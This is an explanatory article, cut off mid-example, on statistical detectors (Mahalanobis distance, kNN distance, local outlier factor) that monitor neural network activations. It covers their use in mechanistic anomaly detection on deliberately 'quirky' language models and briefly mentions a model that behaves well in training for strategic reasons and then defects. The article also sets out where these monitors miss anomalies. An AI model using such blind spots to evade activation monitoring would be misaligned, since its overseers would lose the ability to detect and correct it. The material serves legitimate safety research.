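# Local-density and global statistical methods for detecting outliers in neural network activations

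## What is being detected and how a detector is judged

Outlier detection in neural network activations is a way of monitoring a trained network's internal computation. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The monitor stores the activations for inputs that people have reason to trust, then flags any new input whose activations are too different from the stored ones. Researchers developed the technique mostly on image classifiers. More recently, AI safety researchers have tried it on language models, hoping to detect when a model reaches an acceptable-looking answer in an unacceptable way.

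### A model with two ways of answering

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a small, deliberately artificial version of the problem. They finetuned language models (trained them further on a narrow task) so that a name in the prompt determined how the model answered. In the addition task, the prompt gives a sum and a result, and the model judges whether the result is true. With "Alice" in the prompt, the model learned to judge correctly. With "Bob", it learned to treat a result as true if it equals the real sum with the first digit raised by one. So the model should accept 23 + 45 = 68 under Alice and reject it under Bob, and do the opposite for 23 + 45 = 78. It should reject 23 + 45 = 70 under both names, so Bob's faulty rule gives the right answer there.

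The detector must identify when the model is using Bob's rule, but it is trained only on Alice's examples. With just two names, it could succeed by checking whether the prompt contains "Alice". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore uses 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. Its detectors are trained on easy questions under four of the Alice-like names and tested on hard questions under twelve other names of each type, so every test prompt, normal or anomalous, contains a name and a question absent from the detector's training examples.

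### From activations to an alarm

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input, or for one token of it (a word or a piece of a word). Johnston and colleagues used language models with seven or eight billion parameters, whose activation vectors have several thousand entries. They took most of their activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to. Work on image classifiers typically uses the penultimate layer, just before the network computes its class scores.

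The reference set is the stored activations of inputs taken to be normal. Someone has to confirm that those inputs are normal, so the quirky-model experiments draw them from easy questions, whose answers a person can check. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most neighbouring fields assume the training set contains only normal samples, while anomaly detection in the narrow sense allows for a few abnormal ones hidden among them.

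An anomaly score is a number that is larger the less a new activation resembles the reference set. A score becomes a detector once it has a threshold. Writing s(x) for the score of input x and τ for the threshold, the rule is

flag x if s(x) > τ.

One common way to pick τ is to hold back some normal inputs, score them, and put τ where 95% of them fall below it. This takes no example of an anomaly at all. (Many published scores run the other way, with high values for normal inputs; flipping the sign makes them agree with the convention here.)

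Salehi and colleagues trace interest in outliers to a 1969 definition, on which outliers "deviate markedly from other members of the sample". They point out that this definition doesn't specify how to measure deviation or how much of it counts as "markedly". The threshold sets how much deviation is enough, and two broad families of score measure it.

A global score summarises the whole reference set in a few statistics, such as its mean and covariance (how much the activations vary in each direction, and which entries vary together). The standard example is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new activation is from the mean, in standard deviations along each direction. After computing these statistics, the builder can discard the stored activations. A local score uses only the reference points nearest to the new activation, so the detector must keep the reference set to search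 for them. The kNN distance is the distance from the new activation to its k-th nearest reference point. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around the new activation with the density around its neighbours, so a given gap raises the score more in a dense region than in a sparse one.

### Unfamiliar inputs, unusual processes and harm

A high score shows only that an activation lies far from the reference set. The input may be unfamiliar, the model may have reached its output by an unusual internal process, or the model may be doing something harmful. People tend to treat evidence of one of these as evidence of another, partly because research on the subject started with different questions.

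Work on classifiers started with unfamiliar inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) observed that classifiers often fail without any sign of error when the data change. When given random noise, the paper's handwritten-digit classifier assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. The paper set out standard tasks and measures for detecting whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. Such an example is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, whether or not the model behaves correctly on it. Hendrycks and Gimpel based their scores on the network's output probabilities. Lee and colleagues later applied the Mahalanobis distance to a network's activations, in 2018.

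Whether an input is unfamiliar is a poor guide to whether a network will get it wrong, according to *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022). They took a network that classified 93.7% of its test images correctly and brightened the images step by step. Accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. It isn't clear at which step the images become out-of-distribution (OOD). If the line is drawn at factor 2, a perfect OOD detector rejects all the images brightened by that factor, four-fifths of which the network would have classified correctly, and passes all the untouched ones, including the 6.3% that the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues want researchers to judge monitors by the errors they catch, a target they call out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how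 to set thresholds, adopts the same target. Some errors, such as a mislabelled holiday photo, do no harm, but errors are still much closer than unfamiliarity to what an operator cares about.

An unusual input can also produce an activation that is not unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then gave it dogs. The network had not needed any feature that separates cats from dogs, so the dogs' activations overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance did barely better than guessing. A better score cannot fully solve this problem. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier directly on normal and OOD activations from larger networks, an advantage no real detector has, and it still could not separate the harder datasets cleanly.

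Interest in unusual internal processes comes largely from Paul Christiano, who proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. His proposal, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, came out of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory. It uses the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. On the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. If a robber swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames, the predicted image stays the same but the reason for it changes. Christiano wants to detect that change. He distinguishes this from looking for odd inputs, since a model can process an innocuous input anomalously or an outlier normally. The vault example illustrates his main intended application, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means finding out what a model knows about the world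 when people cannot trust its output alone. He thinks the method might also help with a model that behaves well throughout training for strategic reasons and then stops once it is in use.

An unusual process is not necessarily a bad one. If the reference data contain no attempted robberies, a clever defence that stops a robber is also a new reason for the diamond to be safe, and ARC concedes that a detector might flag it as readily as tampering. This may be tolerable in some uses, since a flag can send the case to a human for review.

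Christiano's proposal was about explanations of a model's behaviour, not distances between activations. There is no agreed formal definition of an anomalous mechanism yet, and Erik Jenner and collaborators, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, describe finding one as arguably the biggest part of the problem. Statistical methods use outlier scores in place of a definition. They rely on the hypothesis, which Johnston and colleagues state explicitly, that unusual processes will produce activations that are statistical outliers. This could hold for some models and tasks and fail for others.

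The quirky models help to distinguish unfamiliar inputs, unusual processes and wrong answers. A hard question under a new Alice-like name is unfamiliar, yet the model handles it by its normal process. The sum 23 + 45 = 70 under Bob involves the unusual process, but the model's answer is not wrong. *MAD research update*, an earlier EleutherAI report on the same line of work, includes a plot that shows two of these differences separately. For questions about city populations, activations from a middle layer separated Alice from Bob along their direction of greatest variation, and the easy reference questions from the hard but normal ones along the next direction. A score that adds up departures in every direction would respond to both differences.

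Harm can also occur without any anomaly, and activation scores can do little to detect it. If the builder had mistakenly collected the reference set under Bob-like names, Bob's rule would be the normal process and Alice's correct answers would be the outliers.

The same problem arises in aviation safety. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) starts from guidance by EASA, the European aviation regulator, that treats the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation as separate things to monitor. A valid-looking runway image may yield a confident numerical estimate, and checks on both can pass, even when the internal features on which the estimate should depend are missing.

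### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore adopted the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is now the usual measure. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

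Suppose five normal inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and five anomalies score 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. There are 25 ways to pair an anomaly with a normal input. The anomaly scores higher in all but three of them, where the anomalies scoring 5, 6 and 7 are paired with the normal input scoring 8. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88. It depends only on the order of the scores, so raising the top anomaly from 10 to 1,000 would not change it.

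FPR95 is the share of anomalies accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. With only five normal inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to sit just above 8. The anomalies at 5, 6 and 7 then get through, and FPR95 is 3/5, or 60%. One awkward normal input has done all the damage. A threshold between 4 and 5 would have caught every anomaly, at the price of one false alarm. (The name confuses people. "FPR" stands for false positive rate, and the "positives" here are the normal inputs, so a false positive is an anomaly let through. Guérin and colleagues use the same term for a valid input that the monitor rejects.)

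On real data too, a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many anomalies. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested Hendrycks and Gimpel's method on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using images from another collection as the anomalies. The AUROC was 95.3%, but 34.7% of the anomalies passed at the 95% threshold. Their own method, ODIN, raised the AUROC by less than four points, to 99.1%, but let through only 4.3% of the anomalies, about an eighth as many.

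AUROC is computed without a threshold, so it also doesn't show how hard one is to choose. Mallen and colleagues report AUROC because it doesn't require a threshold, and add that choosing one may be hard when the reference set contains only easy questions. For example, easy Alice questions might score between 1 and 2, hard Alice questions between 4 and 5, and hard Bob questions between 8 and 9. The AUROC on the hard questions would be 1, but a builder who used the available easy questions to set the threshold at 2 would flag every hard question under either name. A good AUROC means that a workable threshold exists, but the builder may have no way of finding it from the reference set. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how rare anomalies are.

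### One input at a time, or a batch

In the online setting, the detector has only the reference set and must assess each new input on its own as it arrives. In the offline setting, it also has a batch of test inputs, which are marked as separate from the reference set but not labelled as normal or anomalous.

The batch helps because anomalies of the same type tend to resemble one another. A hundred Bob-like answers may shift the batch in a common direction that would not be detectable from any single answer, and an offline score can look for directions in which the batch varies more than the reference set does. EleutherAI suggests that this advantage shrinks if there are more types of anomaly than examples, since each anomaly may then be of a new type. Bob has a single faulty rule, which suits the offline setting, and offline detectors did modestly better in Johnston and colleagues' tests.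 Johnston and colleagues compare the offline setting to a low-stakes deployment, where an operator can collect failures and improve the detector over time. An operator needs online detection if even the first failure would do too much harm. The Mahalanobis distance, kNN distance and LOF all work online.

### What the builder has to choose

The builder of a detector first chooses which layer's activations to use, and this choice can determine whether the detector works. In EleutherAI's plots of the population questions, the activations at layer 1 formed strong clusters that had nothing to do with Alice or Bob, but by layer 16 the two were clearly separated. The builder then decides whether to score the raw activations or preprocess them, for instance by dividing each by its length so that only its direction counts, or by keeping fewer dimensions. Next, the builder chooses a global or local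 score and, for a local score, how many neighbours to use. The threshold has to reflect how harmful a missed anomaly would be compared with a false alarm.

The reference set also needs updating over time. Normal activations change when users ask new kinds of questions. They also change when developers retrain the model, which leaves the reference set with activations from the old version.

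## How global and local scores are computed

Let z be a new activation with d entries, and let the reference set contain n activations. The scores differ mainly in how much of the reference set's shape they capture.

### Distance from a single mean

The simplest global score uses the mean μ of the reference set and its covariance matrix Σ, which has d rows and d columns. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

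M(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Papers usually leave out the square root in the Mahalanobis distance, since taking it would not change the order of the scores. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call this distance "marginal" because it ignores which class each reference activation belongs to.

The effect of Σ⁻¹ is easier to follow along the principal directions of the reference set, which are perpendicular directions along which its activations vary without correlation. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th direction and lᵢ is how far z lies from the mean along it, then

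M(z) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d.

Suppose an activation has two entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where both entries rise together and 0.1 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2/1.9, or about 1.05, and 2/0.1, or 20. The point (1, −1) scores higher because the two entries rarely differ by that much in the reference set.

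Each term in the sum averages about 1 over normal inputs, so the sum averages about d, which is several thousand for a language model. An anomaly that differs from normal inputs along only a few directions has to make those few terms large enough to raise the sum noticeably.

M(z) can be computed for any reference set, but it ranks activations by how rare they are only if the set forms a single elliptical cloud, such as a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve extended to d dimensions). For a Gaussian, the logarithm of the density at z is −M(z)/2 plus a constant. If the reference activations form two equal, separate clusters, the mean falls in the empty space between them, and an activation there gets the lowest possible score.

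### One mean per class

The activations of an image classifier do tend to form clusters, one for each class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore gave each class c its own mean μ_c. They kept a single covariance Σ for all classes, which they estimated by subtracting from each reference activation the mean of its class and pooling the remainders. The score is the distance to the closest class:

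S(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

If two classes are centered at −1 and 1 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, the midpoint now scores (1/0.25)² = 16 instead of 0.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by a link to the classifier itself. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries for each class, and a function called softmax turns those sums into probabilities. Suppose instead that each class were Gaussian with the same covariance, and that someone used Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each class given z. The logarithm of that probability would be

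−½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) + log(frequency of class c) + a term common to all classes.

Multiplying out the first part gives a term zᵀΣ⁻¹z that is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the entries of z plus a constant for each class, which is what a softmax layer computes. Lee and colleagues infer that the activations of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. This inference is only suggestive, because other distributions also lead to a softmax classifier.

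The derivation helps explain how a distance can flag inputs that the classifier labels with confidence. The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z grows as z moves away from all the classes. This term is part of the distance but cancels out of the class probabilities, so the classifier can assign a high probability to one class even when the activation is far from everything in the reference set.

As a check, Lee and colleagues classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the accuracy of the softmax layer on three datasets. This is good evidence that the nearest mean usually belongs to the correct class, but weaker evidence about the edges of each class, where a detector has to set its threshold.

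Other researchers have found the Gaussian model a poor fit. Kamoi and Kobayashi object to the shared covariance. A softmax layer compares directions more than positions, so the classes tend to stretch outward from the origin, and classes that stretch in different directions cannot share one covariance. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard normality test on each class's activations and rejected the Gaussian model at the 5% level. With enough data, such a test will reject even a harmless departure from normality, so the size of the departure matters more than whether the test rejects.

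The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class's activations are Gaussian and that all classes share the same variance. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested these assumptions on several classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. The lengths of Gaussian activations would vary little within a class, but in a network called SwinV2-B they varied far more, both within classes and between them. Müller and Hein also measured how much each class's variance departs from the shared one, on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement. SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and DeiT3 scored 0.24, but a third network, trained with a different recipe, scored only 0.05. The Mahalanobis distance detected outliers well in the third network and much less well in SwinV2-B. The assumptions can therefore hold well enough to be useful, but a builder needs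 to check them for each network.

In the published method, Lee and colleagues also change each input slightly before scoring it, in the direction that lowers its distance to the nearest class. They found that this separates normal inputs from anomalies better. They also compute the score at several layers and add the results, with weights learned from validation examples. Müller and Hein note that later work mostly uses the penultimate layer alone.

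### Subtracting the distance to a background

Summing over all d directions makes anomalies that resemble the reference classes harder to detect. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a simple simulation. The normal points come from two classes in 1,024 dimensions, with means of −1 and 1 in the first dimension and 0 in all the others. The standard deviation is 0.25 in every dimension. The anomalies are centred on −3 and 3 in the first dimension and otherwise have the same distribution as the normal points.

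In the first dimension, a typical anomaly is 2 units, or eight standard deviations, from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to its squared distance. The other 1,023 dimensions add about 1,023 to the score of every point, normal or anomalous, but this amount varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 45. That variation makes the difference of 64 hard to detect. The AUROC was 83%, although the first dimension alone separates the two groups completely.

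Ren and colleagues' remedy is to fit one more Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to the whole reference set without regard to class. They then subtract the distance to this background:

R(z) = min over c of [(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)].

In the 1,023 uninformative dimensions, the background Gaussian is nearly identical to the class Gaussians, so the two distances cancel, including their noise. In the first dimension, the background has a variance of about 1.06 because it covers both classes. A point at 3 therefore has a background distance of 9/1.06, or about 8.5, and keeps a relative score of about 55. A normal point at 1 scores about −1. The AUROC rose to 100%.

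The relative distance is a likelihood ratio. Apart from a factor of 2 and a constant, R(z) is the log density of z under the background minus its log density under the best-fitting class. It shows whether z fits any particular class better than it fits the reference set as a whole. Ren and colleagues point out that any pair of density models could replace the Gaussians. They tried normalising flows, neural networks trained to estimate densities, and found that subtracting a background helped with these too.

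The subtraction relies on the anomaly showing up in directions that distinguish the classes. If an anomaly in the simulation had a normal first entry but a second entry of 10, which is 40 standard deviations out, both distances would rise by about 1,600 and the relative score would barely change. The method also needs at least two classes, because with only one, the class Gaussian and the background are the same and every activation scores zero. Anyone monitoring a language model on open-ended text would have to divide the reference set into groups first.

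### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture describes the reference set as a weighted sum of J Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance:

p(z) = π₁ N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_J N(z; μ_J, Σ_J).

Here N(z; μⱼ, Σⱼ) is the density at z of a Gaussian with mean μⱼ and covariance Σⱼ, and the weights πⱼ are positive and sum to 1. The anomaly score is −log p(z). Fitting a mixture requires no class labels because the usual algorithm alternates between estimating which Gaussian each activation belongs to and re-estimating the Gaussians.

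The number of components determines how global or local a mixture's score is. With one component (J = 1), the mixture ranks activations exactly as the single-mean Mahalanobis distance does. Lee and colleagues' score is close to that of a mixture with one component per class and a shared covariance, except that it uses only the nearest component instead of summing over all of them. At the local extreme, a mixture with one small Gaussian centred on each reference activation is a kernel density estimate, and only nearby reference activations affect the score.

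Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class takes a lot of data. For an activation with 2,048 entries, each matrix has about 2.1 million distinct values, and a thousand images per class are too few to determine them all. Müller and Hein report that mixture models have worked on small problems where researchers also changed how the network was trained. Attempts to fit them to an existing ImageNet classifier have so far failed.

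### Distance to the k-th neighbour

The kNN distance score, r_k(z), is the Euclidean distance from z to its k-th nearest reference activation, so it requires no model of the reference set's shape. Sun and colleagues divide every activation by its Euclidean norm before computing the distances.

This distance is also an estimate of density. Draw a ball around z that is just large enough to reach its k-th nearest reference activation. The ball contains k of the n activations, so it holds roughly k/n of the probability. Dividing by the ball's volume gives

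p(z) ≈ k / (n · c_d · r_k(z)^d).

Here p(z) is the density of normal activations at z, r_k(z) is the kNN distance, and d is the number of dimensions. The constant c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions: 2 on a line, π in a plane and 4π/3 in ordinary space. With 1,000 reference points in a plane and k = 10, a kNN distance of 0.5 gives a density of 10/(1,000 × π × 0.25), or about 0.013. A distance of 1 gives a quarter of that. (After Sun and colleagues' length normalisation, the activations lie on the surface of a sphere, so the exponent becomes d − 1.)

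Since k, n and d are the same for every input, a larger kNN distance always means a lower estimated density, so the detector can rank inputs by density without computing it or c_d. The estimate assumes that the density is roughly constant inside the ball. A small k keeps the ball small, but its radius then depends on the random positions of a few activations. Increasing k reduces this noise but may make the ball cover regions of quite different density.

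Some detectors average the distances to all k neighbours instead of taking only the last. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, treat both as cases of one formula,

D_q(z) = ( (r₁^q + r₂^q + … + r_k^q) / k )^(1/q),

where r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours. Setting q = 1 gives the average, and letting q grow without limit gives the k-th distance. If three neighbours lie at distances 1, 1 and 4, the average is 2 and the k-th distance is 4. Sun and colleagues found little difference between the two on ImageNet.

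The kNN distance is computed locally, but the detector applies one threshold to it everywhere. If part of the reference set is sparse, the normal activations there have large kNN distances, and the threshold has to be high enough to accept them. The same threshold then applies near a dense cluster, where a much smaller distance might be unusual.

### The local outlier factor, step by step

The local outlier factor adjusts for that difference by comparing each point with its own neighbours. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced it in 2000 in *LOF*, where they argued that being an outlier is a matter of degree. The calculation has four steps.

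1. The k-distance of a reference point o is the distance from o to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference points.
2. The reachability distance from a point p to a neighbour o is the larger of two numbers, the actual distance between them and the k-distance of o.
3. The local reachability density of p is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from p to its k nearest neighbours.
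4. The LOF of p is the average local reachability density of those neighbours, divided by the local reachability density of p.

A LOF near 1 means that p is about as crowded as its neighbours. A LOF of 2 means that the neighbours are about twice as crowded as p.

The reachability distance in step 2 keeps the density estimates stable. Without it, two reference points that were extremely close together would have very high densities and would inflate the LOF of everything near them. Treating every point within o's k-distance as equally far from o reduces this effect. It does not help if more than k reference activations are identical, as they might be if the same prompt appears many times. Their k-distance is then zero and their density infinite, so the builder should remove duplicates first.

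Take six reference points on a line: a tight cluster at 0, 1 and 2, and a loose one at 100, 110 and 120. With k = 2, the first three steps give these values:

| Reference point | Two nearest neighbours | k-distance | Average reachability distance | Local reachability density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 2 | (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | (2 + 2)/2 = 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 2 | (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 | 0.667 |
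| 100 | 110, 120 | 20 | (10 + 20)/2 = 15 | 0.0667 |
| 110 | 100, 120 | 10 | (20 + 20)/2 = 20 | 0.05 |
| 120 | 110, 100 | 20 | (10 + 20)/2 = 15 | 0.0667 |

The point at 1 has two neighbours, each 1 unit away. Both neighbours have a k-distance of 2, so the smoothing raises both reachability distances from 1 to 2.

The nearest neighbours of a new point at 5 are the points at 2 and 1, which are 3 and 4 away. Both distances exceed the neighbours' k-distances, so the reachability distances are also 3 and 4. Their average is 3.5, which makes the local reachability density 1/3.5, or 0.286. The two neighbours have an average density of (0.667 + 0.5)/2 = 0.583, so the new point's LOF is 0.583/0.286, or about 2.04.

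A new point at 130 has neighbours at 120 and 110, at distances 10 and 20. The k-distance of 120 is 20, so both reachability distances are 20 and the new point's density is 1/20 = 0.05. The neighbours' average density is (0.0667 + 0.05)/2 = 0.0583, so the LOF is 0.0583/0.05, or about 1.17.

kNN distance ranks 130 as more anomalous than 5, with scores of 20 and 4, while LOF ranks 5 as more anomalous. The reference points at the ends of the loose cluster also have kNN distances of 20, so a kNN threshold must be at least 20 to accept the whole reference set. Such a threshold would also accept any point between the tight cluster and 21, which is nearly ten cluster widths beyond the tight cluster's edge. The LOF values of the reference points run from 0.88 to 1.33 in both clusters, so an LOF threshold of 1.5 would accept them all. It would also accept 130 but flag 5, because it allows a new point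 to lie about 20 units outside the loose cluster but only about 2 units outside the tight one.

LOF defines density as the inverse of a distance, not as probability per unit of volume. If a point in d dimensions is twice as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs, the kNN formula gives it a density 2^d times lower than theirs, but its LOF is only about 2. This keeps the numbers manageable when d is in the thousands, but it also means that a point with a LOF of 2 isn't necessarily half as likely as its neighbours.

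Breunig and colleagues define scores for points that are already in a dataset. A monitor has to score new activations, and it should search for their neighbours only in the reference set. If it also searched among the new activations, a group of similar anomalies could count as one another's neighbours and appear ordinary. Gu and colleagues also test a simpler version of LOF that omits the reachability step and divides a point's D₂ by the average D₂ of its neighbours. With the k-th distance in place of D₂, the point at 5 would score 4 divided by the average of 2 and 1, or 2.67, and the point at 130 would score 20 divided by the average of 20 and 10, or 1.33. These scores rank the two points in the same order as LOF does.

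### What theory guarantees for nearest neighbours

Gu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a nearest-neighbour detector makes mistakes only near the edge of the normal region. They allow a share ε of the stored points to be unidentified anomalies. The normal points occupy a bounded region, and every anomaly lies at least a distance η from it. The normal region must have no thin spikes, meaning that a small ball of radius r around any normal point must contain at least a·r^b of the normal probability, where b is the intrinsic dimension of the data. The factor a measures how densely normal data surrounds the point, and it must be larger deep inside the region than near its edge.

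Let m = k/n be the share of stored points in a neighbourhood, and let a point's score be its kNN distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius (m / (a(1 − ε)))^(1/b) around a normal point holds enough normal points that its kNN distance is at most that radius. Other anomalies make up at most a share ε of the stored points, so if m is greater than ε, a neighbourhood around an anomaly must extend across the gap to include normal points, and the kNN distance is at least η. Deep in the normal region, a is large and the bound on the kNN distance is smaller than η, so normal points there score below every anomaly. Near the edge, a is small, and a normal point may score as high as an anomaly.

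Because m must exceed ε, k has to be more than 100 if 1% of a reference set of 10,000 activations are anomalies of the same kind. Otherwise, all of a new anomaly's neighbours could be stored anomalies. With a clean reference set, ε is zero and any k satisfies the condition.

The analysis so far concerns the true distribution, but a detector has only a sample. Gu and colleagues bound the error in the kNN distance of a new point by a constant times β² + β√(k/n), where β shrinks roughly as √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With Sun and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10 (n = 50,000 reference activations, d = 512 entries each and k = 50), β² + β√(k/n) is about 0.5 at 95% confidence. This value is in units of probability, and the neighbourhood contains a probability of only 0.001. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the method to work with enough data, but no useful guarantee for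 a reference set of this size. The method may still do well at this size because the bound covers worst cases.

Sun and colleagues asked when a threshold on the kNN distance is the best possible rule. They suppose that a share ε of the new inputs are anomalies (here ε refers to the inputs being tested, not to the reference set). If p_in and p_out are the densities of normal and anomalous activations, Bayes' rule gives the probability that z is normal as

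(1 − ε) p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z)].

The Bayes rule flags z when this probability falls below a chosen level β (a different quantity from the β in Gu and colleagues' bound). Computing the probability requires p_out, which is unknown. Sun and colleagues assume that anomalies never occur where normal activations are dense and are spread evenly everywhere else. Outside the dense region p_out is then constant, so the probability of being normal falls whenever p_in falls. The rule therefore flags inputs where p_in is below some cutoff. Replacing p_in with the kNN estimate turns this cutoff into a threshold on the kNN distance.

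The theorem's exact threshold depends on ε and on how thinly the anomalies are spread, both unknown. Its proof also sets the boundary of the dense region at whatever value makes the equation hold. In practice, Sun and colleagues choose the threshold that accepts a fixed share of normal inputs, such as 95%. The theorem does support ranking inputs by kNN distance: if anomalies are equally likely anywhere outside the dense region, the inputs with the largest distances are the most suspicious.

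Real anomalies may well cluster, and the "Bob" rule in the quirky models could easily produce such a cluster. Suppose normal and anomalous inputs are equally common. Normal activations have density 0.2 at point A and 0.1 at point B, while anomalies have density 1 at A and 0.1 at B. An input at A is then normal with probability 0.2/1.2, or 17%, and an input at B with probability 0.1/0.2, or 50%. The input at A is more suspicious, although normal activations are denser there. Scoring inputs by normal density would therefore rank the two in the wrong order, even with a perfect density estimate.

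Neither theorem covers LOF, which ranks 5 as more anomalous than 130 in the worked example. The kNN formula gives a density of 0.042 at 5 and 0.008 at 130, so if anomalies were evenly spread, 130 would be the better candidate. LOF's ranking is right only if anomalies are more common around dense clusters than in sparse parts of the space, for instance because they are slightly altered versions of common inputs.

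### Memory and time

A global score needs much less storage than a local score. For activations with 2,048 entries, the covariance has 2,048², or about 4.2 million, values, which take up 17 megabytes at four bytes each. Storing a mean for each of a thousand classes adds 8 megabytes. A local score uses stored activations, and a million of them take up about 8 gigabytes. The difference is similar for language models. With 4,096 entries, a covariance takes up 67 megabytes, while a million stored token activations take up 16 gigabytes for each monitored layer.

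Subsampling greatly reduces the memory and computation a local score needs. Keeping 1% of the activations, for example, reduces the 8 gigabytes to 80 megabytes. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet activations, reduced k from 1,000 to 10, and detected anomalies about as well. The value of k has to shrink with n because the density formula depends on them only through k/n, so reducing both by the same factor leaves the typical radius almost unchanged.

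The global score also takes fewer multiplications. If the builder rescales the space once so that the covariance becomes the identity matrix, scoring an activation against a thousand class means takes about six million multiplications, while comparing it with a million stored activations takes about two billion. However, Sun and colleagues measured 35.8 milliseconds per image for the class-based Mahalanobis distance and 10.3 for kNN, on a network that needs about 7 milliseconds to process an image with a simple output-based score. These timings show that kNN search can be fast enough to run alongside a classifier, but they don't establish that the Mahalanobis distance is slow. The kNN search used Faiss, a heavily optimised library, and the operation counts suggest that the Mahalanobis code was much slower than it had to be.

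The Faiss index in those tests compares each new activation with every stored one. Approximate search avoids this, for example by dividing the reference set into groups and searching only those closest to the new activation. Sun and colleagues cite work that searches billions of images in milliseconds this way. Approximate search can miss true neighbours. If it computes exact distances to the points it examines, these misses can only make the kNN distance too large, which adds false alarms. Setting the threshold with the same approximate search compensates for the average error.

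LOF takes longer to set up than the kNN distance because it requires finding the neighbours of every reference activation to store each one's k-distance and local reachability density. Sun and colleagues' timings imply roughly 3 milliseconds per search, so a million activations would take close to an hour. After that, scoring a new activation takes one neighbour search and k lookups, which is about as fast as computing the kNN distance.

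The scores also differ in how easily a builder can extend the reference set. Lee and colleagues add a new class by computing its mean and its own covariance, Σ_new, and then updating the shared covariance:

Σ ← (C/(C + 1)) Σ + (1/(C + 1)) Σ_new,

where C is the number of existing classes. This gives every class the same weight, however many examples it has, and requires none of the old activations. For a kNN detector the builder simply appends the new activations. Under LOF, each addition can change the k-distances of nearby reference points, and through them the densities of points further away, so the builder has to recompute part of the stored table.

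## Which anomalies each score catches and misses

A score misses anomalies when the reference set does not have the shape the score assumes, as three small examples show. In each example, activations have two entries, the reference set contains 1,000 points drawn from Gaussians, k is 10, and the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. The kNN and LOF values are typical values calculated from the distributions, so a particular random sample would give slightly different numbers.

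### Between two clusters

The reference set consists of two clusters of 500 points, centred at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The new activation is at (0, 0), the mean of the reference set, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0. Its kNN distance is about 2.8, the radius at which a circle around the origin includes ten points from the edges of the clusters. The kNN threshold is about 0.8, so the local score easily catches the anomaly.

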